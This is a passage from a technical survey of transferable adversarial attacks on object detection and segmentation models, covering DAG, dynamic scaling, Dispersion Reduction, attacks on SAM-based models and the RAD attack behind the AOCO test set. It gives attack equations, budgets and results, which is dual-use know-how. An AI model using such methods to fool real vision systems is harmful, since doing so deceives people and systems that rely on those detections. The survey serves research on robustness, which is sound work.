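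Some patches depend on a mechanism that the target detector may lack. Attention-Fool, which Jayasundara and colleagues describe, makes nearly every position in the image attend to the patch. In DINO, each position attends to only a few sampling points, so a single patch cannot attract them all. Alam and colleagues had to design a pair of patches for such models, one of which redirects nearby sampling points towards the other.

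Patch results are not comparable with results for small perturbations, because patches are limited in area, while small perturbations are limited in how much they can change each pixel value (epsilon). In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a perturbation with an epsilon of 8 has an ℓ₂ norm of at most about 3,100. A 50 by 50 pixel patch whose values differ from the original by 100 has a norm of about 8,700, though it covers only 5% of the image. These norms are not enough to determine which attack is stronger, because a patch's effect also depends on its position, its shape and whether it covers the object. Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark for this reason.

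Similar percentage drops in mAP can be misleading. YOLOv8 lost 76% of its mAP to CamoShift examples made on COMO, and YOLOX lost 76.1% to OSFD examples made on Mask R-CNN. CamoShift placed a visible patch on each vehicle and edited a second image, while OSFD changed no pixel value by more than 7. Comparing their transfer would require testing both on the same detectors and photographs, with a common measure of how much each attack changes the images.

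## How far attacks transfer between segmentation models and between tasks

Segmentation differs from detection in several ways that affect transfer. Every pixel is a separate target for the attacker, so the loss averages over a fixed set of classifications, without the shifting proposals that complicate attacks on detectors. To handle objects of different sizes, some models process the image at several resolutions, while others pool features over regions of several sizes or sample pixels further apart. Like detectors, most segmentation models start from a pre-trained classification backbone, often the same one.

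### Early tests: backbone and scale

Xie and colleagues computed DAG perturbations on several versions of FCN, an early segmentation network, and tested them on the other versions and on DeepLab, a later network. The table gives mIoU in per cent on 736 PASCAL VOC photographs.

| Perturbation from | FCN, AlexNet | FCN, VGG-16 | FCN, VGG-16, more training data | DeepLab, VGG-16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
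|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.04 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 3.98 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 46.21 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Sum of the two | 4.83 | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |
| The same sum, shuffled | 48.03 | 65.47 | 67.09 | 70.69 | 76.04 |

Sharing a backbone mattered more for transfer than sharing a design. DeepLab with VGG-16 lost 36% of its mIoU under the perturbation from the surrogate, FCN with VGG-16. FCN with AlexNet lost only 4%, although it has the same design as the surrogate, and DeepLab with ResNet-101 lost only 3%.

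Image scale also affects how well attacks transfer. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) studied a version of DeepLab that processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. They computed perturbations at one scale or at all three, with an epsilon of 8, and measured what share of its clean IoU each model kept.

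| Tested on | Ten steps, made at 50% | Ten steps, made at 100% | Ten steps, made at all three scales | One step, made at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab at 50% | 18.0% | 96.9% | 20.0% | 84.8% |
| DeepLab at 100% | 100.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 37.7% |
| DeepLab at all three scales | 99.6% | 91.9% | 21.5% | 62.3% |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | 99.4% | 80.3% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 98.4% | 84.9% | 78.5% | 65.8% |

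The three DeepLab branches share their weights, so the perturbations failed to transfer even when the network was the same and only the image size differed. Arnab and colleagues say this is because convolutional networks are not invariant to scale. Shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine perturbations, but this cannot fully explain the failure because perturbations made at 50% size also failed at full size.

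The one-step attack transferred better to FCN than the ten-step attack did. This doesn't show that the ten-step attack overfitted, because the two attacks differ in more than their number of steps. The ten-step attack pushed each pixel towards its least likely class, while the one-step attack only raised the loss. The one-step attack also changed nearly every pixel value by the full 8, while the ten-step attack probably changed many by less.

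### Overfitting and dynamic scaling

In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of attack steps affects transfer. They ran BIM with an epsilon of 0.03 (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale) and tested the images on other models as the attack went on.

With classifiers as surrogates, transfer improved for the first 10 or 20 steps and then declined, more sharply for ResNet than for VGG. Among the segmentation surrogates, perturbations computed on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone began to overfit after about five steps, while those computed on FCN with VGG-16 showed no overfitting after 10,000 steps.

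Gu and colleagues blame the skip connections in ResNet, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. They also suggest that averaging the loss over all pixels makes the gradient follow the surrogate more exactly. The loss might explain why the ResNet-based surrogates overfit so fast, but not why the VGG-based ones never did, since both use the same loss. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the backbone, because every VGG-based surrogate was an FCN and every ResNet-based one was a PSPNet or a DeepLabv3. The design of the later stages could be responsible instead. Testing an FCN with a ResNet backbone would have shown whether the backbone or the later stages caused the difference.

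Even without overfitting, transfer from FCN remained incomplete, and Gu and colleagues suspected scale. Their remedy, dynamic scaling, resizes the image at every step by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and resizes the label mask to match. With S for the resizing, the attacker solves

maximise the average of L( S(x + δ), θ, S(y) ) over resizings S,  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This resembles DIM, except that the labels change size too. The table gives mIoU in per cent on PASCAL VOC.

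| Surrogate and attack | FCN, VGG-16 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.10 | 78.55 | 79.11 | 78.17 | 80.55 |
| FCN, VGG-16, fixed scale | 0.69 | 29.79 | 40.32 | 31.95 | 41.19 |
| FCN, VGG-16, dynamic scale | 0.41 | 12.21 | 20.38 | 9.69 | 23.70 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50, fixed scale | 44.17 | 5.09 | 37.06 | 6.57 | 38.98 |
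| PSPNet, ResNet-50, dynamic scale | 19.95 | 2.07 | 16.10 | 2.56 | 18.57 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50, fixed scale | 26.19 | 3.63 | 22.01 | 3.14 | 22.58 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50, dynamic scale | 19.63 | 2.31 | 12.32 | 2.15 | 13.64 |

The two FCN rows are the cleanest comparison, because both attacks ran for 1,000 steps and only the resizing differed. Resizing reduced the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-50 from 29.79% to 12.21%. For the ResNet-based surrogates, the fixed-scale attacks ran for five steps, the number that transferred best, and the dynamic-scale attacks ran for 1,000. Resizing also stopped these surrogates from overfitting, so the extra steps became useful. The gains on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, were similar.

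Dynamic scaling also fixes most of the problem that Arnab and colleagues found. When the image was half its original size, PSPNet with ResNet-50 scored an mIoU of 64.0% under a fixed-scale perturbation made on the same network, compared with 21.85% under a dynamically scaled one. The claim in the paper's title holds for undefended models, but the method did little against adversarially trained ones. One such PSPNet scored 73.46% on clean images, 65.70% under the fixed-scale attack from an ordinary PSPNet and 64.41% under the dynamic-scale attack.

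As in the DAG results, the backbone affected transfer more than the design did. Even at a fixed scale, adversarial images made on PSPNet with ResNet-50 reduced DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 to 6.57%, but reduced PSPNet with ResNet-101 only to 37.06%.

*SegTrans* (2025) still describes transfer between segmentation models as poor and attributes this to the models' reliance on context. Its attack divides the image into regions, remaps their content to produce varied copies, and computes the perturbation on them, which makes the perturbation depend less on the scene as a whole. The attack significantly improved transfer across four models and three backbones without extra computation.

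For patches, the closest evidence is in *SwitchPatch* (2025), which presents a physical patch whose attack goal can be switched. Its success rates were 46.7% to 60.2% for transfer between SegFormer and SETR, both transformers, but only 18.7% to 38.7% for transfer between either of them and DeepLabv3, a convolutional network.

### Transfer between tasks

A perturbation that transfers between two segmentation models does not necessarily harm a detector. Xie and colleagues tested this on 687 VOC photographs with segmentation labels. Scores are mAP for Faster R-CNN and mIoU for FCN, both as percentages.

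| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | FCN, AlexNet | FCN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 |

Perturbations made for the VGG-16 detector lowered the VGG-16 segmentation network's score by 22%, and those made for the segmentation network lowered the detector's score by 18%. Perturbations transferred between networks with the same task but different backbones lowered scores by at most 5%. The perturbation from the ZFNet detector lowered the score of the FCN with AlexNet by 11%, perhaps because ZFNet is a modified AlexNet, but the reverse attack lowered the detector's score by only 2%.

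#### From a classifier to both tasks

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, used ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. Their attack needs no labels and ignores the classifier's output. It picks a middle layer k, whose features are Fₖ, and solves

minimise std( Fₖ(x′) )  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 16

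where std is the standard deviation of all the values in that layer. The idea is to lower the contrast of the features, much as lowering the contrast of a photograph makes objects harder to see. Suppose that a layer outputs the features (0, 0, 4) and that a later unit detects wheels by reading the third. Flattening them to (1, 1, 2) halves the unit's response from 4 to 2. Lu and colleagues argue that the attack always weakens a strong response in this way, whatever the task. That is too strong, because a unit that adds up all three features would still respond with 4 or so. But a detector of specific patterns is likely to suffer.

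The table shows results on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Each score compares a model's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image, so a model unaffected by the attack would score 100.

| Attack on VGG-16 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DeepLabv3 | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps of 1 | 31.6 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 |
| PGD, 100 steps of 4 | 18.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
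| Dispersion Reduction, 100 steps of 4 | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 12.4 |

All of these targets failed badly, even though none has a VGG backbone. Random noise of about this size had little effect on the detectors that Li and colleagues tested, so noise is unlikely to be the reason.

The new loss deserves less credit than the paper gives it. PGD on the classifier's ordinary loss did almost as well with the same number and size of steps. For detection on COCO and VOC, Lu and colleagues report an average mAP of 12.8 under their attack and 16.7 under the best earlier one, a version of TIM combined with DIM. But the 16.7 averages that attack's weaker and stronger settings. Their figures for the stronger setting alone average 14.7, which halves the gap. They also saw no overfitting in transfer across tasks with up to 500 steps, unlike in transfer between classifiers.

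The perturbation budget, epsilon, made a large difference to the attack's strength. In the supplement by Lu and colleagues, Dispersion Reduction with 20 steps of size 1 on VGG-16 left YOLOv3 with an mAP on COCO of 21.2 at an epsilon of 16 and 31.5 at an epsilon of 8. DeepLabv3's mIoU was 20.8 and 34.4 at the same two budgets. Combining all three surrogate classifiers barely improved the attack over using VGG-16 alone.

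The group also attacked Google's commercial vision service, whose models and training data are private. They used VGG-16 to make adversarial versions of 100 photographs. Agreement between the service's object detections on these images and on the clean photographs was 32.9, compared with 100 without an attack. The test was small, but the attackers could not have known of anything the service's models shared with VGG-16.

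#### Why an earlier study found no transfer

In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) created adversarial images by attacking VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 classifiers. The images had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet or the instance segmentation model Mask R-CNN. The evidence is a few example images rather than mAP over a test set.

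They attribute the failure to cropping. They argue that detectors crop out each object before classifying it, and one of their adversarial images was classified correctly again after they removed a few rows and columns of pixels. But Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN crop features computed from the whole image rather than its pixels, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, does not crop at all. Detectors do resize their input, which could weaken a fragile perturbation, but resizing did not protect the detectors that Lu and colleagues attacked.

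The attacks themselves explain more of the weak transfer. Two of the three, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, search for a very small change that just fools the surrogate, so it may not fool a different model. DAG transfers weakly for a similar reason. The third attack took a single gradient step towards a chosen label, "tennis ball", and targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. Its epsilon was 0.3, but the paper does not give the pixel scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 255, a change that small would disappear when the image is saved with whole-number pixel values.

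A shared backbone cannot account for the disagreement. Gurbaxani and Mishra used ResNet-50 as a surrogate against detectors built on ResNet-50 and saw no transfer, while Lu and colleagues achieved strong transfer from VGG-16 to models without it. The likeliest reading is that a shared backbone decides whether a tiny perturbation transfers at all, and matters much less to an attack with 100 steps and an epsilon of 16. (RAD, the AOCO attack, also harms instance segmentation models.)

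### Segment Anything and the models built on it

Since 2023, many developers have built segmentation systems on Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). A user prompts SAM by marking an object with a point or a box, and the model returns a mask without a class label. A large transformer image encoder performs most of the computation, and a small decoder combines its features with the prompt. To adapt SAM to a new task, developers typically fine-tune the encoder lightly and train a new decoder.

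Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, asked whether an attacker with only the public SAM could harm such adapted models without knowing their task or training data. The basic attack pushes the encoder's features as far as possible from their clean values. Fine-tuning weakens it because the gradient is a product of one term per layer. If Jᵢ is the term for layer i in SAM and Hᵢ the change that fine-tuning makes to it, the attacker follows the first of these gradients but needs the second:

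gₛ = ∇L · J₁J₂…Jₘ,  gₜ = ∇L · (J₁ + H₁)(J₂ + H₂)…(Jₘ + Hₘ)

Small changes in many layers multiply, so the two gradients can point in quite different directions. Because the attacker does not know the Hᵢ, the paper's attack, UMI-GRAT, adds random noise to each layer's features in the loss so that the perturbation works for many possible changes. It also starts from a universal perturbation, one that harms most images, computed in advance on 20,000 photographs.

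*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related attack, VeSCA, on more models. VeSCA computes several perturbed versions of an image such that mixtures of them also distort SAM's features, then uses a random mixture. This serves the same purpose as searching for flat maxima. VeSCA also pulls the features towards the average of 40 photographs from SAM's training data. Without this step, the error of the shadow model below rose to only 6.3 instead of 13.2.

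Both papers used an epsilon of 10. The medical row comes from Xia and colleagues and the others from Qin and colleagues.

| Model built on SAM | Score | Clean | Feature attack with momentum | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | Dice overlap (%) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 | not tested |
| Camouflaged animals and objects (CAMO) | structural similarity | 0.847 | 0.372 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
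| Roads in satellite images | recall (%) | 67.9 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Shadows | balanced error (%), higher is worse | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Grounded SAM | mAP (%) | 51.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

The simple attack already did most of the possible damage to the camouflage model, whose images resemble SAM's training photographs. On CT scans, which don't resemble those photographs, adding the noise term alone lowered the Dice overlap from 40.8% to 6.3%, while adding the universal starting point alone lowered it only to 37.5%. The shadow model's error rose 13-fold, but the model still did much better than random guessing, which would give a balanced error of 50%.

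Qin and colleagues also ran Attack-SAM, which targets all of SAM, not just the encoder. It left the road model with a recall of 47.1%, more than twice as high as under VeSCA. They suggest that Attack-SAM overfits SAM's own decoder, which the adapted models have replaced.

#### Newer versions of SAM

SAM3, released in 2025, takes a noun phrase such as "yellow bus" and segments every matching object. It estimates the probability that the concept is present anywhere in the image and multiplies every candidate mask's score by that probability. A mask that scores 0.9 passes the usual threshold of 0.5 when the presence probability is 0.9, since the product is 0.81, but fails if the probability drops to 0.5, which gives 0.45.

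In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) computed a single perturbation, with an epsilon of 8, for all images and phrases. They trained it on 100 images and tested it on samples from five datasets, where it reduced the average mask AP from 59.4 to 18.7. Attacking the presence probability but not the individual mask scores left the AP at 57.3, so the presence gate is not a weak point.

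They also recomputed earlier attacks on SAM3. DarkSAM, designed for SAM, left the AP at 59.5, and UAP-SAM2, designed for SAM2, left it at 56.8. These figures show that the older attacks' objectives suit SAM3 poorly, but they do not measure transfer from the older models, because every perturbation was computed on SAM3 itself. GRAT, by Xia and colleagues, was the exception and lowered the AP to 21.8, close to the new attack's result.

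An attack on a promptable model also has to transfer between prompts, because the attacker does not know which prompt the user will give. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) optimises its perturbation over point, box and text prompts together, concentrating on the prompt of each type that is hardest to attack. In tests on the original SAM, *DarkSAM* (2024) found that perturbations made with box prompts generally transferred to point prompts better than the reverse.

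#### What counts as an unseen model

*DarkSAM* also reports excellent transfer from SAM to HQ-SAM and PerSAM. Both keep SAM's encoder frozen and change only what comes after it, so an attacker who has SAM has nearly all of the target. Neither model was used to compute the perturbation, so both count as unseen, but the test is close to a white-box attack. The medical and road models differ more from the surrogate because fine-tuning changed their encoders, though they also began as copies of it.

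For models built on a shared encoder, it helps to know how much of the target's weights the surrogate already contains. If someone made a fixed test set by attacking SAM's encoder, a model could score low because it is fragile or just because its developers started from SAM. Shared weights may also explain the older results, in which attacks passed so easily between PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50, since both probably started from the same pre-trained weights.

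A target with different pre-training from the surrogate is a harder test of transfer. Wang, Zhang and Yang found that their perturbation also works on SAM3.1 without further optimisation, but SAM3.1 is closely related to the surrogate. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which introduced UAP-SAM2, says it remains unclear how well examples made on SAM2 transfer to segmentation models outside the SAM family.

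## The AOCO test set and the attack behind it

AOCO (Adversarial Objects in Context) is a fixed test set of 10,000 perturbed photographs from COCO. *Attack on Multi-Node Attention for Object Detection* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) presented it as the first adversarial dataset for object detection. The revised version of the paper, *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, also calls it the first for instance segmentation. The photographs were perturbed with an attack first named ATTACTION and later renamed RAD, the name other researchers use.

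### Why there was no earlier set

A fixed test set needs perturbations that transfer, and Chen and colleagues thought no earlier attack on detectors transferred well enough. They believed this was because nobody had found a property that different detectors share. An attack on a shared property should harm every detector that has it.

This account leaves out two attacks from 2019. Lu and colleagues' Dispersion Reduction had already transferred strongly from classifiers to detectors at an epsilon of 16. UEA used Faster R-CNN as its surrogate and lowered the mAP of the one-stage detector SSD300 on PASCAL VOC from 76.1 to 20.0, according to figures collected by Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. DAG lowered it to 64.0. But UEA's perturbations on Faster R-CNN changed pixel values by up to 34% of the full range, more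 than five times the limit in AOCO.

Comparing detectors was also difficult for practical reasons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many groups never released their attack code and that the released programs often depend on incompatible software. Testing on stored images avoids both problems because researchers don't have to run the attack code themselves.

### Relevance maps

RAD builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's output. This method gives each output a starting amount of relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, with larger shares going to the units that contributed more. When the relevance reaches the image, it forms a map of how much each pixel contributed. RAD is designed to weaken this map, whereas most attacks are designed to change the prediction directly.

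The starting amounts determine what the map explains. A version for classifiers, called SGLRP, explains a single output t. If yₙ is the probability that the network gives to output n, the starting relevance is

Rₙ = yₙ(1 − yₙ) for n = t,  Rₙ = −yₜ · yₙ for every other n

The negative amounts suppress the parts of the image that support other outputs. This makes sense for a classifier, where the other classes are wrong answers, but a detector's other outputs may be correct detections of other objects.

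Suppose a detector initially assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a television, 0.8 to a chair, and 0.1 to a bounding box that contains no object.

| Outputs explained | Television | Chair | Empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television only | 0.09 | −0.72 | −0.09 |
| Chair only | −0.72 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Sum of the two | −0.63 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| Both together, as in RAD | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.085 |

Adding the separate explanations makes both objects count as irrelevant, because each is highlighted once and suppressed once, and the suppression is stronger. With 20 objects, each would be suppressed 19 times. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the rule to cover a set T of m outputs at once:

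Rₙ = yₙ(1 − yₙ) for n in T,  Rₙ = −(1/m) · (sum of yᵢ over all i in T) · yₙ for every other n

Now only outputs outside the set receive negative relevance. The new rule is also m times faster than making separate maps, since it needs only one backward pass through the network.

### From the map to a perturbation

RAD repeats four steps:

1. Run the surrogate on the current image and select the 20 class scores with the highest confidence.
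2. Compute one relevance map for all 20 together.
3. Compute the gradient g of the map with respect to the image.
4. Move the image against this gradient, so that the map becomes weaker.

The update is

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ − α · g / (‖g‖₁ / N) )

where N is the number of values in the image, so ‖g‖₁/N is the average size of the gradient. With a step size α of 2, a pixel value with an average gradient moves by 2, and one with three times that gradient moves by 6. The clip function then keeps every value within epsilon of the original. Like DAG, and unlike PGD, RAD preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's values.

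In fewer than 5% of iterations, the map was too faint to give a usable gradient. This may happen because yₙ(1 − yₙ) is close to zero whenever an output is close to 0 or 1. In these cases, Chen and colleagues switched to DAG's loss, and the gradient recovered after one iteration.

The group chose 20 outputs by experiment, as a compromise. A larger set covers more boxes but takes more GPU memory, while a smaller one concentrates the attack on a few boxes. With a single output, RAD reduces to the attack used to make the 2020 version of DAmageNet. The group expected that attack to work poorly on detectors because a detector's result depends on many outputs. Choosing outputs by confidence alone may select several from overlapping boxes around the same object, so the 20 outputs may cover fewer than 20 objects.

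Chen and colleagues compared RAD with other attacks on the same YOLOv3 surrogate, all with an epsilon of 16 and ten steps. The table gives mAP on COCO, and its last column is the average of the published scores for seven detectors not used in the attack. For the noise control, they resized the photographs and added random noise.

| Images | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Mean of seven unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
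| Clean | 33.4 | 40.8 |
| Noise control | 31.4 | 33.3 |
| Dfool (lowers the class scores of the original boxes) | 2.5 | 31.9 |
| Loc (shrinks the original boxes) | 0.2 | 28.6 |
| DAG, with RAD's update rule | 0.6 | 25.6 |
| RAD | 1.2 | 22.9 |
| RAD with scale averaging, as in AOCO | 0.7 | 19.1 |

RAD attacks class scores because, the group says, attacking box size does more damage to the surrogate but transfers less well. The group cites Dfool and Loc as evidence, but the results for those two attacks contradict the claim about transfer, because Loc did more damage than Dfool to the surrogate and to all seven unseen detectors. DAG did transfer better than Loc, but it lowers the class scores of 3,000 boxes, far more than Loc attacks, so its advantage may come from the number of boxes and not from targeting class scores. Running RAD on box sizes instead of class scores would have been a cleaner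 test.

Much of the improvement in transfer over early attacks seems to come from larger perturbations. DAG's original perturbations were tiny, so the group gave it a new update rule to make the comparison fair. With larger perturbations, DAG lowered the unseen detectors' mAP to 7.7 points below the noise control, even though it doesn't target any property the detectors share. Replacing DAG's loss with the relevance map lowered their mAP by another 2.8 points.

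Scale averaging, the technique behind SIM, contributed 3.8 points, more than the relevance map did. Random resizing lowered the mean by only about 0.1. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* says in its abstract that RAD beats existing results by more than 20%. In the early figures, mAP on unseen detectors was 11% lower under RAD than under DAG, and 26% lower once RAD used scale averaging. A fair test of the relevance map would give DAG scale averaging too.

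### Do detectors share relevance maps?

RAD relies on the claim that different detectors have similar relevance maps, so that weakening one detector's map will weaken the others. The direct evidence is visual. YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN produce similar-looking maps for a photograph of a stop sign, but the group did not measure the similarity.

All three detectors also found the stop sign, so their maps should be bright around it even if they have nothing else in common. A convincing test would check, across many photographs, whether the maps resemble each other more than they resemble a simple map that is bright inside the true boxes. If they don't, the maps share only the locations of the objects, which an attacker can read from the labels.

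Even if the detectors' maps were similar on clean images, that would not establish that a perturbation weakens all of them. The group's examples show the surrogates' maps losing their structure after an attack. For unseen detectors, the examples show wrong predictions but not the maps, so they don't show whether the attack weakens those maps too, which is supposed to be why it transfers.

In one of these examples, a photograph of a desk perturbed on Mask R-CNN, five unseen detectors missed the laptop, the keyboards and the mouse, and four of them reported a bed that was not there. RAD does not target a particular wrong label, so their agreement may mean that they respond to the perturbation in a similar way. But this is only one photograph, and all the detectors learned "bed" from the same COCO images.

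RAD's lead over DAG is indirect evidence for the claim because the two attacks shared a surrogate, a budget and an update rule. But weakening a relevance map also changes the backbone's features, and attacks such as OSFD transfer well by distorting those features without using relevance.

Yahn and colleagues used AFOG, an attack that learns which parts of an image to perturb most, and found that its learned maps can differ between detectors for the same photograph. The maps sometimes emphasise unexpected areas, such as the sky above a boat. This is only weak evidence against RAD's premise, because the maps show where perturbations do the most damage, not what the detector relies on.

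### How the group made the images

AOCO uses all 5,000 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set, and uses each of them twice.

| | Detection half | Segmentation half |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Surrogate | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
| Attack | RAD with scale averaging | RAD with scale averaging |
| Epsilon, step size, steps | 16, 2, 10 | 16, 2, 10 |
| Long side of the image | 416 pixels | 448 pixels |
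| Root mean square change | 6.47 | 6.61 |

The average change is well below the limit of 16, because most pixel values have a modest gradient and their changes never reach the limit. It is a little below the average in the 2020 DAmageNet, but around ten times the average for the original DAG perturbations.

The two halves differ in both surrogate and image size, so a model that scores better on one half is not necessarily better at that half's task. The 10,000 images also show fewer than 10,000 distinct scenes.

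Chen and colleagues also suggest using AOCO for adversarial training. But AOCO is made from COCO's validation photographs, so a developer who trains on it can no longer use those photographs to measure accuracy on clean images.

### How much of the drop is adversarial

Shrinking a photograph lowers a detector's score even without an attack. Most COCO photographs are 640 pixels on their long side, so reducing this to 416 discards more than half the pixels. For the noise control, the group resized the photographs to 416 pixels and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9, to account for both this loss and the effect of random changes.

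The table shows the detection results, with clean scores measured on the original photographs. The last column gives the drop from the clean score to the control score as a share of the drop from the clean score to the AOCO score.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Noise control | AOCO | mAP lost on AOCO | Share of the loss also found in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 14.6 | 50.2% | 30% |
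| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.7 | 97.9% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 16.3 | 57.2% | 32% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 58.2% | 38% |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 20.4 | 51.5% | 33% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 19.1 | 55.1% | 35% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 22.3 | 51.2% | 35% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 23.8 | 49.3% | 35% |

Faster R-CNN loses 23.7 points on AOCO. Resizing and noise alone cost it 9.1, so up to 38% of its loss may be ordinary degradation, and at least 14.6 points are due to the attack. The 38% is an upper limit because the control's noise is stronger than the perturbation. A standard deviation of 9 corresponds to a root mean square change of about 9, compared with 6.47 in AOCO, and about 7% of the noise values exceed the attack's limit of 16. (The calculation assumes that degradation and attack simply add up, which may not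 be quite true.)

The control does not separate the effects of resizing and noise, but the differences between detectors suggest how much each mattered. YOLOv3 lost only 2.0 points. Its surrogate copy takes 416-pixel images, and if the tested copy did too, resizing did not lower its score and noise caused the whole loss. SSD512, which takes 512-pixel images, lost 4.4 points. The other six detectors lost between 6.9 and 9.1 points. Detectors of their kind usually process larger images, so resizing was probably the bigger cause of their losses.

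#### Did every unseen detector lose half its mAP?

Six of the eight unseen detectors in *Relevance Attack on Detectors* lost more than half of their mAP, not all eight as the abstract states. EfficientDet lost 35% and Hybrid Task Cascade lost 49.3%.

More detectors lose over half of their score when boxes must fit more accurately. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, only RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN do. At 0.75, every unseen detector except EfficientDet does. So detectors still find some objects on AOCO but draw less accurate boxes around them. Lower resolution could produce the same pattern, so the attack may not be the only cause.

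Measured against the noise control, losses for the seven unseen detectors in the table range from 39% for Hybrid Task Cascade to 48% for RetinaNet. These losses are substantial, and random noise cannot explain them. AOCO shows that all seven are vulnerable to perturbations computed on a detector with a different design.

#### What AOCO adds to a ranking

AOCO is less useful for telling these detectors apart. It ranks the seven unseen detectors in the table in the same order as the noise control. Cascade R-CNN scores slightly higher than Mask R-CNN on clean images, but lower on both AOCO and the control. Six of the seven detectors score between 14.6 and 15.2 points lower on AOCO than on the control. SSD512 scores only 10.3 points lower, but it had the lowest score to begin with.

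Subtracting 15 from the control scores would therefore have predicted most of these AOCO scores. The one exception is EfficientDet, which lost less. It is the most accurate of the nine detectors on clean images and the only one with an EfficientNet backbone, so either could explain its smaller loss, much as with DINO in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

### The segmentation half

Chen and colleagues tried three surrogate models before choosing one for the segmentation half of the test set. The table gives mAP for instance masks under RAD with scale averaging.

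| Images | Mask R-CNN | Cascade Mask R-CNN | Hybrid Task Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.0 | 39.4 | 40.8 |
| Noise control | 31.0 | 31.9 | 33.5 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Made on RetinaNet | 11.6 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Made on Mask R-CNN (AOCO) | 1.2 | 11.1 | 11.8 |

On AOCO, the two unseen models lose 72% and 71% of their mAP. About a quarter of that loss also appears in the control. The true share is probably lower, because the control images were noisier and also smaller than the 448-pixel images in this half.

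These results are weak evidence about segmentation models in general. Cascade Mask R-CNN and Hybrid Task Cascade both extend Mask R-CNN, the surrogate, and have the same type of backbone. In earlier experiments with both detectors and segmentation networks, perturbations transferred most easily between models this similar. The group did not report AOCO scores for models with an unrelated design.

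The choice of surrogate considerably affects how well the attack transfers. Cascade Mask R-CNN has an mAP of 18.6 on images made with YOLOv3 and 11.9 on images made with RetinaNet, although both surrogates are one-stage detectors that produce no masks. The backbone is a likely reason, since RetinaNet normally uses a ResNet, like the segmentation models, while YOLOv3 uses DarkNet-53.

RetinaNet might have been a better source model for a shared test set. Images made on it damage the two unseen models nearly as much as those made on Mask R-CNN, with scores within about a point. Using RetinaNet would also have left Mask R-CNN as a third unseen model, with a score of 11.6. Mask R-CNN's score of 1.2 on AOCO measures a white-box attack, because the AOCO images were made on that model.

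#### Transfer from detection to segmentation

Chen and colleagues also present these results as evidence that the attack transfers between tasks, with mAP losses of over 70%. Only the images made on Mask R-CNN caused losses that large, and Mask R-CNN is itself an instance segmentation model. Among the pure detectors, images made on YOLOv3 removed 50% to 53% of the mAP, and images made on RetinaNet removed 68% to 70%.

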